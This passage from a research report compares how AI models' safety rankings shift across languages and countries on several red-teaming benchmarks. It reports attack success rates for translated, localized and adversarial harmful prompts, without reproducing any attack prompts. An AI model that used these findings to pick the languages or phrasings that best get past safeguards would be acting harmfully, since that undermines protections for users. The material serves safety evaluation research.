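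On HarmBench, which covers more low-resource languages, a model's average can hide large differences between languages. Olmo's rate is 2.4% in French and 3.9% in German, but 25.1% in Bengali and 25.8% in Albanian. Apertus-v1.5-8B averages only 1.9% across the translations, with 0.1% in German, but its rate is 11.1% in Hausa and 15.5% in Yoruba. Apertus, Llama and Olmo have similar rates in Yoruba (15.5%, 16.0% and 16.8%), although they scored 0.0%, 13.0% and 0.0% on the English originals. Qwen3.5-27B stays at or below 1.2% in every language.

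### A steadier order among commercial models

All eight MSafeTemp models are open, and developers of commercial models may put more work into safety in other languages. *AIR-BENCH Live* covers 14 models, both open and commercial. It gives each model one score for the 670 English prompts and another for all 2,680 prompts, which also include Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. A higher score means a safer model.

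Most models score about the same on the full set as in English. Excluding GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, whose filters blocked every prompt, the average score is 0.03 lower on the full set. Three models score slightly higher on the full set, and two score the same on both. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the exception, falling from 0.65 in English to 0.53 on the full set.

The order changes only in the middle. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 tie for first with both the original and the translated prompts, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.3. DeepSeek V3.2, DeepSeek R1 and Mistral Large are in the last three places with both. The other seven models move as follows, with ranks in brackets.

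| Model | English prompts | All four languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.67 (5) | 0.60 (6–7) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 (6) | 0.53 (10–11) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.64 (7) | 0.64 (5) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.63 (8) | 0.60 (6–7) |
| Kimi K2 | 0.62 (9) | 0.58 (8) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.61 (10) | 0.53 (10–11) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (11) | 0.57 (9) |

*AIR-BENCH Live* does not report a rank correlation either. Its scores give a tau-b of 0.85 for all 14 models, 0.80 without the two that never received a prompt, and 0.35 for only the seven models in the table. The overall figure is high because a few models are so much safer or less safe than the rest that no plausible language effect could change their ranks.

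Much of the movement in the middle of the ranking could be noise. With 670 prompts, the 95% margin on the gap between two of these models is about 0.05 if results are not paired by prompt, and the models ranked fifth to tenth in English are within 0.06 of one another. The reversal between Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o is more likely to be real. Flash leads by 0.09 in English and trails by 0.04 on the full set. English prompts make up a quarter of the full set, which shrinks GPT-4o's lead. Without them, Flash averages about 0.49 and GPT-4o about 0.57.

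*AIR-BENCH Live* also allows a comparison within English, because it is a rewritten version of a 2024 benchmark and the same judge model scored the same models on both sets of English prompts. For the 12 models that answered for themselves, tau between the old and new English rankings is 0.55. Kimi K2 is second on the old prompts and seventh on the new ones. Rewriting the English prompts changed the order more than adding three languages did, although the rankings with and without the added languages both include the same English prompts, which makes them more alike.

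This benchmark is probably steadier than MSafeTemp because of the overlap with English and the wider spread of the models, rather than the choice of languages. In the WildGuard half of MSafeTemp, tau-b with English is 0.47 for Spanish, 0.62 for Portuguese and 0.69 for Japanese, close to the median for all 43 languages. Several of the seven models in the middle are old (GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B both date from 2024), so their exact places are little guide to the models a company would choose among today.

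### Nine models from 2024 and early 2025

The order of older models also changed with the language. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models in 12 languages on 45,000 items. Most of the models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Each model received a vulnerability score (lower is safer) that combines a multiple-choice test of whether the model recognises harmful prompts with a test of how it responds to them.

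Tau between the English order and the order in each other language, calculated from their table of scores, averages 0.64. It is highest for Russian, at 0.94, where one of the 36 pairs reverses. It is lowest for Korean, at 0.39, and Hungarian, at 0.33, where 12 pairs reverse. The only two low-resource languages, Bengali and Malay, both have a tau of 0.67, which is higher than for Korean or Hungarian.

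First place is less stable here than in the 2026 results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is safest in English and seven other languages, but GPT-4o is safest in Malay, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that ranks sixth in English, is safest in Chinese, Hungarian and Bengali. Qwen comes first in Hungarian because the models ahead of it in English do much worse there. Claude's score, where higher means less safe, doubles from 13.95 in English to 28.27 in Hungarian, while Qwen's barely changes, from 27.64 to 26.69.

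These figures are weaker evidence about language than those from MSafeTemp. Ning and colleagues combined translated prompts, prompts adapted to the local culture and text collected from native sources, so the Hungarian and English scores come from different sets of prompts as well as different languages. Ning and colleagues also publish no confidence intervals, and several English scores are nearly equal. Gemma-2-27B and DeepSeek-V3, for example, differ by 0.1 points.

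### Why a closed gap does not settle the order

There is also evidence that the problem has shrunk. When Zhang and colleagues repeated MultiJail, 22 of 61 newer model configurations did worst in English, so English is no longer reliably the safest language.

The ranking might change in translation even if the gap between English and other languages closed completely. The gap is usually an average over models, so a rise in attack success for some models can cancel a fall for others. These opposite changes can still reorder the models. In MSafeTemp's HarmBench results, attack success averaged over the eight models rises only from 4.6% on the English originals to 6.1% in translation, but Olmo's rises by 13.7 points and Llama's falls by 7.7.

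*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) provides a second example that includes commercial models. The team, from Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, wrote or collected 1,235 harmful tasks about national security and public safety, and native speakers translated them into Korean. They gave the tasks to 14 models, of which five were closed commercial models, five were open and four came from Korean developers. In one version, each task was a plain request of one or two sentences. The models complied with 9.6% of these requests on average, and the English and Korean rates differed by only 0.9 percentage points, so the gap between the languages appears closed.

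The two groups in that average moved in opposite directions: in Korean, the five closed models complied 4.5 points less often on average than in English, while the five open models complied 6.0 points more often. HyperCLOVA X, a Korean model, complied 15.0 points less often in Korean. If each model moved by its group's average, an open model that was less than 10.5 points safer than a closed one in English would be less safe than it in Korean. When the average compliance rate is below 10%, few models are that far apart.

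The results changed again with the longer, adversarial versions of the same tasks. On the 565 tasks that did not refer to any particular country, 12 of the 14 models gave less harmful help in Korean than in English. The average fall was about 10 points on Lee and colleagues' 100-point risk scale, but Mistral Large 3 fell by 28. Lee and colleagues had refined these prompts on mostly American models, and they suspect that some lost their effect in translation. The size of the fall differed greatly between models, so the English ranking was no more reliable a guide to the Korean ranking than it was with the short requests.

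The order can also stay mostly intact when the gap is large. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, for three languages from the WildGuard half of MSafeTemp, with the reworded English prompts for comparison.

| Model | English | French | Latvian | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.6 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
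| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 9.6 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 4.1 | 5.4 | 10.7 | 10.3 |
| Apertus-70B | 4.3 | 8.8 | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| Apertus-8B | 6.3 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.9 | 7.7 | 2.2 | 9.9 |
| Average | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 7.1 |
| Tau-b with English | | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.76 |

Latvian has the lowest agreement with the English order of all 43 languages, even though the models' average safety is almost the same in both. Llama goes from last to third in Latvian while Olmo and Apertus-70B get much worse, and these changes nearly cancel out in the average. Yoruba ties for the highest agreement, although its average safety is much lower than that of English, because most models get worse together. Five of them end up between 9.6% and 10.8%, so their exact order means little, but the three models ahead of them are the same three as in English.

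When models refuse almost every harmful request in every language, the differences between them can be too small to rank them reliably. MultiJail has 315 requests per language, so one harmful answer changes a model's rate by 0.3 points. If two models have true rates of 1% and 2%, the 95% margin on the gap is about 1.9 points when their answers are not paired by request, nearly twice the gap itself. Their order could therefore differ between English and Swahili by chance alone, just as easily as between two English tests.

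## Does the order hold when the prompts are written for each country?

The safest and least safe models mostly keep their places from country to country, while the models between them often swap. The fullest evidence comes from *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten leading models on prompts written for ten countries, with one language per country. Each country's test covers 50 kinds of harm. Half are the same everywhere, such as phishing and election disinformation, and half are specific to the country. South Korea's list includes fraud involving *jeonse*, a lump-sum housing deposit.

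Language models proposed local harms and wrote requests in the local language, and two native speakers per country chose which requests to keep, leaving 150 for each country. An automated process turned each request into three attack prompts, or 450 per country. The judge model, GPT-5.2, counted an attack as successful if the answer gave any harmful help, even partial or indirect. The benchmark also covers 27 local models, some of which avoid harm mainly by giving irrelevant answers. It tests cultural sensitivity separately.

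The table gives attack success rates in percent for four of the ten countries, with ranks in brackets.

| Model | US | South Korea | Japan | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.4 (1) | 4.9 (1) | 4.7 (1) | 9.1 (1) |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.1 (2) | 38.9 (4) | 21.1 (4) | 26.2 (3) |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 4.0 (3) | 7.1 (2) | 6.0 (2) | 21.1 (2) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 7.1 (4) | 29.1 (3) | 19.6 (3) | 40.4 (4) |
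| Gemini 3 Flash | 29.1 (5) | 74.2 (8) | 62.4 (7) | 80.0 (8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.4 (6) | 61.8 (6) | 38.9 (5) | 78.4 (7) |
| GPT-5-mini | 37.3 (7) | 69.3 (7) | 75.8 (8) | 84.7 (9) |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4 (8) | 45.3 (5) | 58.0 (6) | 63.8 (5) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.0 (9) | 97.8 (9) | 92.9 (9) | 68.7 (6) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 99.3 (10) | 99.1 (10) | 100.0 (10) | 97.8 (10) |
| Pairs reversed from US | | 7 of 45 | 5 of 45 | 8 of 45 |
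| Tau with US | | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet is the safest model in nine of the ten countries. In India, it gave nine harmful answers and Claude 4.6 Opus gave eight, effectively a tie. Mistral Large 3 ranks last in all ten countries, and Llama 4 Maverick ranks second to last everywhere except the UAE.

These fixed points keep tau fairly high. Among just the five models from Google, OpenAI and xAI (the developer of Grok), five of the ten pairs reverse order between the US and South Korea. Tau is therefore zero, and the American ranking of those five does not help predict the Korean one.

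The US and UAE rankings differ most from the rest, with average taus of 0.75 and 0.73 against the other nine countries. Among the remaining eight, the average tau is 0.90, and France and Indonesia have exactly the same order. The US stands out partly because of Grok, which has an attack success rate of 3.1% there and between 21.1% and 48.2% everywhere else. As with the translated prompts in MSafeTemp, the English ranking predicts the rankings in other languages unusually poorly.

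### Testing one reversal

The order of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash reverses between the US and South Korea. GPT-5.4's rate is 4.9 points higher in South Korea than in the US, and Gemini's is 45.1 points higher.

A test of the gap in each country has to allow for the fact that the 450 prompts are three versions each of 150 requests. If $\rho$ is the correlation between versions of the same request, the standard error becomes

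$$SE = SE_{450}\sqrt{1 + 2\rho}$$

where $SE_{450}$ treats all the prompts as independent. In the worst case, $\rho$ is 1 and the 450 prompts tell no more than 150 would. The table gives the results under both extremes, without pairing the two models' answers by prompt.

| | US | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29.1% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.4 minus Gemini 3 Flash | +11.3 | −28.9 |
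| Standard error, 450 independent prompts | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Standard error, 150 independent prompts | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| p-value, 450 | 0.0003 | below 0.000001 |
| p-value, 150 | 0.04 | below 0.000001 |

GPT-5.4 is clearly safer than Gemini in South Korea. Gemini's lead in the US is significant at the 5% level even in the worst case, but this pair stands out only because its reversal is so large, and the table contains 44 other pairs. Correcting for 45 tests lowers the threshold to about 0.001. Gemini's US lead meets that threshold if the prompts are independent, but not if $\rho$ is 0.5, which gives a p-value of 0.01. The lead is probably real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for GPT-5.4's lead in South Korea.

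There is far less doubt that the change of country affected the two models differently. The gap between them moved by 40 points, which is over five standard errors even in the worst case. Of the ten countries, Gemini 3 Flash is safer in five (the US, France, Indonesia, India and Türkiye) and GPT-5.4 in the other five. Their overall averages, 50.0% and 47.1%, do not show this split.

The evidence for a reversal is stronger for another pair, GPT-5-mini and Llama 4 Maverick. In the US, GPT-5-mini is much safer, with a rate of 37.3% against Llama's 94.0%. In the UAE, Llama is safer, at 68.7% against GPT-5-mini's 84.7%. The UAE gap is 3.3 standard errors in the worst case (p = 0.0008), which is still significant after correcting for 45 pairs, but not after also correcting for all ten countries.

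### Is it the country, the language or the prompts?

Choi and colleagues cannot separate the effect of a country from that of its language, because each country is tested in only one language. Gemini 3 Flash's poor result on the Korean test could be due to the language, the subject matter or the particular requests in that set. They suggest that future work compare countries that share a language, such as Spain, Mexico and Argentina.

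The results contain a hint that subject matter is the smaller factor. Averaged over the ten countries, the models' attack success rate is 44.2% for the shared kinds of harm and 45.3% for the country-specific ones. Grok has the largest difference, at 4.3 points. All ten models rank in the same order on both kinds. This is a weak test because even the shared harms include local details, such as the names of banks and messaging apps.

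Model rankings also vary less between broad topics than between countries. Choi and colleagues report separate rates for crime, self-harm, hate, politics and socioeconomic conflict, each averaged over the ten countries. Tau averages 0.93 between pairs of topic rankings and 0.84 between pairs of country rankings. Some of that difference is noise, because each topic has 900 prompts and each country only 450.

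The selection of attack prompts creates another problem. The researchers kept a prompt only if it had already succeeded against one of three other models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash). This is one reason the rates are much higher than in tests that make harmful requests directly, and a rate of 40% here is weak evidence of how often a model would help with an ordinary harmful request. The selection may also put newer GPT and Gemini models at a disadvantage, because an attack that worked on an older model may be more likely to work on a newer one from the same family than on Claude or Grok. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the selection may affect models unequally.

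Such a disadvantage could lower a model's rank in every country. It could reverse the order of two models between countries only if it were larger in some countries than in others. That is possible because the prompts had to succeed in each language separately.

### Separating the language from the setting

Lee and colleagues designed ROK-FORTRESS to vary language and setting independently. Of its 1,235 tasks, 565 refer to no particular country and exist in English and Korean. The other 670 mention specific places, agencies or events and exist in four versions, one for each combination of language (English or Korean) and setting (American or Korean). Native Korean speakers replaced each American reference with a comparable Korean one and kept the harmful aim the same.

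Each task comes with up to seven yes-or-no questions about the harmful content of an answer, and a panel of judge models answers them. The questions have weights from 1 to 3 according to how dangerous the information would be. If $w_i$ is the weight of question $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 when the answer contains that content and 0 otherwise, the risk score for the task is

$$r = 100 \cdot \frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

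A refusal scores 0. If a task has two items, weighted 1 and 3, an answer that contains only the less dangerous one scores 25. A model's overall score is its average over all tasks, and the 14 models' scores range from about 6 to 51.

The comparison of translated prompts showed that changing the language lowered the average score by about 10 points. Changing the setting lowered it by about 4. Both effects were widespread. All 14 models scored as less harmful in the Korean setting when the prompts were in English, and 11 did when the prompts were in Korean. But the setting affected individual responses in both directions. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a detailed answer to a request about acquiring a gun in Dallas but refused when the city was Incheon. Llama 4 Maverick refused to help with a smuggling route from Mexico to the US but planned one from China to South Korea.

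For the order, what matters is how much the falls differ from model to model. Lee and colleagues give each model's change for the harmful prompts that it did not refuse:

| Model | Fall from English to Korean | Fall from US to Korean setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 28.4 | 1.0 |
| HyperCLOVA X | 19.0 | 5.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.4 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3 | 5.9 |
| K-EXAONE | 14.8 | 12.1 |
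| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.3 | 2.5 |
| Kanana 2 | 8.0 | 3.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| Solar Open | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| o4-mini | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.9 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | −3.0 | 6.4 |

The standard deviation is 8.5 points for the change of language and 2.9 for the change of setting, so language had about three times as much potential to reorder the models. On these answers, Mistral Large 3 could score up to 31 points worse than Qwen3 in English and still be rated safer in Korean. Changing the setting moves most models by 1 to 6 points, which would reorder only models with similar scores. K-EXAONE, a Korean model, is the one large exception.

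Adding the effects of language and setting predicts the results of the fully Korean version fairly well for most models, but not for K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, two of the four Korean models. For these two, the fall from English to Korean was 7 to 8 points smaller in a Korean setting than in an American one, and both differences remained significant after correction for 14 tests. A test that only translated American prompts would therefore overstate how much safer they are in Korean. The other models showed the same tendency, but too weakly to distinguish it from chance.

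The top of the ranking is stable here too. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are among the least harmful models in both languages and both settings. The Korean models' ranks are less certain. The attack prompts were refined mostly on American models, which may make the American models look worse than they would with prompts refined on Korean models.

### Closed and open models

The gap in risk scores between closed and open models depends on the style of the prompt as well as the language. With adversarial prompts, the average risk score was 4.0 points lower in Korean than in English for closed models and 13.7 points lower for open models. Open models were more harmful overall, so the gap was almost 10 points smaller in Korean.

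With direct requests, the gap between the groups widened by 10.5 points instead, because closed models complied less often in Korean and open ones more often. One scale measures how harmful the answers are and the other how often a model complies, but the direction of each change is clear. A buyer who compared a closed model with an open one in English could overestimate the difference for Korean users who disguise their requests and underestimate it for those who ask directly.

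The narrowing would not have been visible from refusal rates alone. The table shows the percentage of adversarial prompts that each group refused. The rows for the American setting also include the 565 tasks with no particular setting.

| Language and setting | Closed models | Open models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, American | 61.2 | 23.2 | 38.0 |
| Korean, American | 65.9 | 26.5 | 39.4 |
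| English, Korean | 63.7 | 25.4 | 38.3 |
| Korean, Korean | 68.2 | 29.2 | 39.0 |

Both groups refuse slightly more often in Korean, and the difference between their refusal rates hardly changes. The gap between the groups narrows because the open models' answers are much less harmful in Korean than in English. Lee and colleagues attribute most of this drop in harmfulness to attack prompts that lost their effect in translation, because the drop disappears for open models when the requests are direct. If they are right, attack prompts originally written in Korean might put the two groups as far apart as they are in English.

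### Swapping in local names

ROK-FORTRESS covers one pair of languages, while MSafeTemp, the collection used in the comparison of translated prompts, does the same for dozens of languages. Neuwinger and colleagues put real local names into the translated requests wherever they fitted, and let a language model rephrase the surrounding sentence. The table gives tau-b between rankings of the eight models.

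| Rankings compared | HarmBench | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| English originals and translated prompts | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| English originals and localized prompts | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Translated and localized prompts | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Translated and localized prompts rank these models similarly, and neither ranking is close to the English one. Language also had more influence than setting in the Korean results. The translated and localized rankings would probably differ more if local authors had written entirely new requests.

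The largest change in order is between Apertus-8B and Apertus-70B, two models from the same developer. When the HarmBench requests are localized as well as translated, the attack success rate rises from 10.1% to 12.2% for Apertus-8B and falls from 13.0% to 6.0% for Apertus-70B, which reverses their order. Both changes are well outside the margin of error in a comparison paired by language. The reversal does not appear on WildGuard, where localizing lowers both rates and Apertus-8B stays slightly ahead.

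For most of the other models, localized prompts were somewhat less successful than translated ones. To find out whether the names or the rephrasing mattered more, the researchers ran a smaller test in 12 languages with two models, Apertus-8B and Olmo-3.1-32B, inserting the same local names but keeping the other wording fixed. Local names alone hardly changed how often these models gave harmful help. The attack success rate for Apertus-8B was 13.1% with local names and 11.2% with generic details, while for Olmo it was 13.3% with local names and 14.0% with generic details.

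Using local details changed which requests the models helped with. Of the requests that succeeded with either generic or local details, fewer than half succeeded with both. Some of this would happen with any change of detail, since the same study found that testing only one set of details per request misses about half of the requests that can succeed. But a developer looking for failures to fix would still find some with the localized prompts that the translations missed, even though both sets rank the models similarly.

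Other researchers have found that models are less safe on local content. SCBX's *ThaiSafetyBench*, which uses 1,954 malicious prompts in Thai, reports that models are significantly more vulnerable to attacks rooted in Thai culture than to generic ones. Lee and colleagues cite a similar result for Korean from the CAGE study. They suggest that it differs from their own because CAGE covers broader kinds of harm and uses prompts generated by a language model. Both the Thai and Korean results describe how safe models are on average, not how they rank.

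Cultural content may affect model rankings more in tests of knowledge. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 models' rankings on a mixed set of exam questions with their rankings on parts of that set. Rankings shifted by an average of 3.7 positions on culturally neutral questions and 7.3 on questions that require cultural, geographic or dialect knowledge.

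## Why does a change of language affect some models more than others?

Model families react differently to a change of language, and researchers can describe these differences much better than they can explain them. The most detailed description comes from Zhang and colleagues, the Stanford team that repeated MultiJail with newer models in May 2026. They gave its 315 harmful requests, each in ten languages, to 16 models from five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek). Most models ran at four levels of randomness, giving 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times, producing 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 judged the answers, and a refusal that still leaked useful details counted as unsafe.

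### From exam scores to refusals

The study adapts item response theory, a set of statistical models that designers of exams such as the GRE use. A plain exam score treats all questions alike, so someone who gets 80% on an easy paper looks better than someone who gets 70% on a hard one. Item response theory instead uses the full record of who answered which question correctly to estimate two things at once, the ability of each candidate and the difficulty of each question. In its simplest form, the chance that candidate $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

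$$P = \sigma(\theta_j - \beta_i), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the candidate's ability and $\beta_i$ is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. It is 73% if ability is one unit above difficulty, and 95% if it is three units above.

For safety tests, the candidate is a model, the question is a harmful prompt, and a safe answer takes the place of a correct one. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted models of this kind to eight safety benchmarks, partly because benchmarks duplicate one another and their averages are hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues add terms for language. In their version, the chance that model $j$ answers prompt $i$ safely in language $L$ depends on the gap between the model's robustness in that language, $r_{jL}$, and the prompt's difficulty in it, $d_{iL}$:

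$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,(r_{jL} - d_{iL})\big), \qquad r_{jL} = \theta_j + \delta_{jL}, \qquad d_{iL} = \beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL}$$

| Term | Meaning | Effect on the order of models |
|---|---|---|
| $\theta_j$ | General robustness of the model | Sets one order for all languages |
| $\delta_{jL}$ | The model's adjustment for the language | Can give a language its own order |
| $\beta_i$ | Difficulty of the prompt | None |
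| $\gamma_L$ | Difficulty of the language | None |
| $\tau_{iL}$ | Extra difficulty of this prompt in this language | None |
| $\alpha_i$ | How sharply the prompt separates robust models from weak ones | None within one language |

Two models that answer the same prompt in the same language share every term except $\theta$ and $\delta$. The model with the higher $\theta + \delta$ is more likely to answer each prompt in that language safely, so its average probability of a safe answer is also higher. If $\delta$ were zero for every model, the models would rank in the same order in all ten languages. The adjustment $\delta$ is therefore the same model-language interaction, measured in units of robustness instead of percentage points.

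Suppose model A has a robustness of 1.5 and model B has a robustness of 1.2. The prompt has a difficulty of 0 and an $\alpha$ of 2, and the second language adds 0.2 to the difficulty for every model.

| Chance of a safe answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 95% | 92% |
| Second language, no adjustments | 93% | 88% |
| Second language, A adjusted by −0.4 and B by +0.1 | 86% | 90% |

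B comes out ahead in the last row because the two adjustments differ by 0.5, which is more than A's lead of 0.3.

The sharpness term $\alpha$ matters when a leaderboard averages over languages. If model A is safer in English and model B is safer in Bengali, which one has the better average depends on the size of each gap, and sharper prompts produce larger gaps. In the study, $\alpha$ ranged from 0.27 to 8.11. An extra 0.5 of robustness would raise the chance of a safe answer from 50% to 53% on the least sharp prompt and to 98% on the sharpest. When Zhang and colleagues ranked configurations by estimated robustness instead of attack success rate pooled over languages, 43% moved by ten places or more. Within any one language, the rankings by attack success rate and adjusted robustness were much more similar.

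English is the reference language, so $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are all zero there, and their values for other languages measure departures from English. The answers alone do not show whether a prompt is hard in Bengali because Bengali is hard for these models or because of something about that prompt. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues chose the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages and held their individual gaps close to zero. They also assumed that most other prompts have little or no gap and a few have a large one. The estimates of $\gamma$ and $\tau$ then had a correlation of only 0.08, compared with 0.94 under a traditional way of choosing the fixed prompts. A correlation of 0.94 would have made the two nearly impossible to tell apart.

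The equation still has no term for, for example, a model that is weak only on weapons requests in Swahili. The analysis would treat such a weakness mostly as noise, although it could change the model rankings on a benchmark with many weapons prompts.

### Which models were least safe in English?

English had the highest attack success rate of the ten languages in 22 of the 61 configurations. The table shows how these configurations are distributed across the five families.

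| Family | Attack success rate, all languages | Configurations least safe in English |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.3–4.4% | 2 of 5 |
| DeepSeek | 2.9–3.0% | 4 of 4 |
| GPT | 4.2–6.6% | 0 of 12 |
| Gemini | 3.5–11.8% | 0 of 24 |
| Grok | 5.3–28.1% | 16 of 16 |

GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as one would expect from the 2023 results. Grok models, by contrast, did worse in English than in Bengali. The non-reasoning versions, which answer without working through the request first, gave harmful help about 35% of the time in English and 18.8% in Bengali. Across all 16 Grok configurations, the averages were 22.0% and 12.3%, which implies about 9% and 6% for the reasoning versions.

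Some of the 22 configurations share a model. When Zhang and colleagues kept only one configuration of each model, six of the 16 (37.5%) were least safe in English: the four Grok models, DeepSeek and one Claude. If language made no difference, English would come last for one or two of the 16 by chance. Six is well above that, but the four Grok models come from one developer and probably share much of their training.

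Grok might have looked safer in low-resource languages because it did not understand the requests. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini look for answers that showed a failure to understand, and recalculated the rates without them.

| Language | Attack success rate | Answers showing incomprehension | Rate without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0% | 0.6% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 15.4% | 4.0% | 16.1% |
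| Swahili | 14.7% | 1.8% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 12.3% | 0.7% | 12.5% |

About 2% of Grok's answers in the three low-resource languages showed that it had not understood the prompt. Removing those answers changed each rate by less than a point, and the English rate stayed at least 6 points above the others. The researchers also read 300 prompts and answers from configurations that did worst in English. They found detailed harmful help in high-resource languages and short refusals in low-resource ones, so the judge had labelled the answers correctly.

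On XSafety, a second dataset, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English, nearly the same share as on MultiJail. Eight of the 22 were GPT configurations, whereas no GPT configuration was least safe in English on MultiJail. XSafety doesn't include Swahili or Javanese, the languages in which GPT had often done worst. Each configuration also answered each XSafety prompt only once, so its safety ranking across languages is noisier. The XSafety results therefore confirm that English is sometimes the weakest language, but not which model families have that weakness.

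On MultiJail, language adjustments were stable when the same model ran at different levels of randomness, differing by only 0.05 on average. The average difference was 0.38 between models from different families with almost the same overall attack success rate. For a prompt of average sharpness, a difference of 0.38 would raise a 5% chance of harmful help to about 12%. Two models that look equally safe overall can therefore differ clearly in a particular language.

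A large adjustment does not always change the order, though. Grok's non-reasoning versions did best in Bengali, but still gave harmful help 18.8% of the time there. No configuration from another family exceeded 11.8% over all languages, so these versions probably rank near the bottom in every language. The order is more likely to change between DeepSeek and Claude, which both have overall rates of around 3%. DeepSeek was generally safer outside English, while most of Claude's adjustments went the other way. Zhang and colleagues print exact rates by language only for Grok and show the rest as colours on a heat map, so readers can't tell from the paper how the five families rank in each language, though they could calculate it from the released answers.

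Some of the study's correlations are not evidence that the order of the models is stable across languages. The correlation of 0.88 compares versions of the analysis that use different reference languages. Each version draws on answers in all ten languages, so the figure indicates how much the results depend on the choice of reference language, not how closely the English ranking matches the ranking in another language. The agreement of over 0.90 within each language compares two ways of scoring the same answers.

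Individual prompts also vary far more than the models' language profiles do. Zhang and colleagues tested how well simple averages predict whether an answer will be safe, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model's overall rate of safe answers scored 0.701, and its rate for each language scored 0.711. The rate for each prompt in each language, with no information about the model, scored 0.894. Knowing how a model behaves in Thai therefore adds little to a prediction about one answer in Thai. Differences in how models behave in a language can still decide a close ranking, because the models face the same prompts and the differences between prompts cancel out.

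### Is the cause too little safety training outside English?

Developers are widely thought to do most of their safety training in English. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a Frontier Model Forum industry brief on testing AI models for risks from mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks, says that safety training is weakest in lower-resource languages. The forum represents companies that do this training, so its view has some weight, but this claim is not a measurement.

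If some developers' training covered a language better than others' did, that would explain why the ranking changes. GPT and most of the Claude configurations fit this explanation, because their language adjustments are mostly negative outside English. SeaLLM-v2, which was trained for Southeast Asian languages, also fits.

Grok and DeepSeek were safer in Bengali than in English, which a shortage of safety training in Bengali cannot explain. A generally permissive approach to safety does not explain it either, because DeepSeek had one of the lowest attack success rates in the study. A direct test would be to give one model extra safety training in a single language and see whether its rank improves only in that language. Zhang and colleagues suggest a related experiment, training models on the prompts with the largest gaps between languages, but they have not run it.

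### Why might a model be weakest in English?

The prompts may be part of the reason. People wrote the MultiJail requests in English and designed some of them to avoid the cues that make models refuse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such wording may work better in English than in translation. They also note that every model received the same prompts, so the wording is unlikely to explain why Grok did worst in English and GPT did not. This argument is strong only if the wording affects all models about equally. Without those cues, a model that relies heavily on particular English ones could become less likely to refuse than other models, and the results do not rule this out.

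Safety filters are another possible explanation. Zhang and colleagues speculate that filters may react more readily to text in low-resource languages, which would make a system look safer in those languages even if the underlying model were not. Outright blocks do not explain Grok's results, because they affected less than 1% of its answers in each of the four languages in the table and were more common in English than in Javanese or Swahili. However, a filter that steers the model toward a refusal without visibly blocking the request would not appear in these counts, so filters could still have affected the results.

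Developers may also have different goals for their models. A company that gives more weight to helpfulness may accept more risky answers, and if it adjusts that balance mainly on English conversations, the effect could be largest in English. Zhang and colleagues interpret the differences between model families as a sign of such goals. All four Grok models did worst in English, whether or not they used reasoning, so the cause is probably something that xAI's models have in common. It could be a goal, training data or a filter, and the study has no evidence about what any developer intended.

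Tokenization, the way a model splits text into pieces called tokens, is another possible cause, because a sentence in a low-resource language often takes more tokens than the same sentence in English. Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.011) between this extra length and $\tau$, the extra difficulty of a prompt in a language. But $\tau$ is the same for all models, so tokenization could still affect some models more than others. The researchers list it among the causes they cannot distinguish.

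### Is a model safer in the languages it knows best?

General skill in a language could affect safety in either direction. A model with weak Korean might miss the harmful meaning of a request and comply, or it might write an answer too poor to help anyone.

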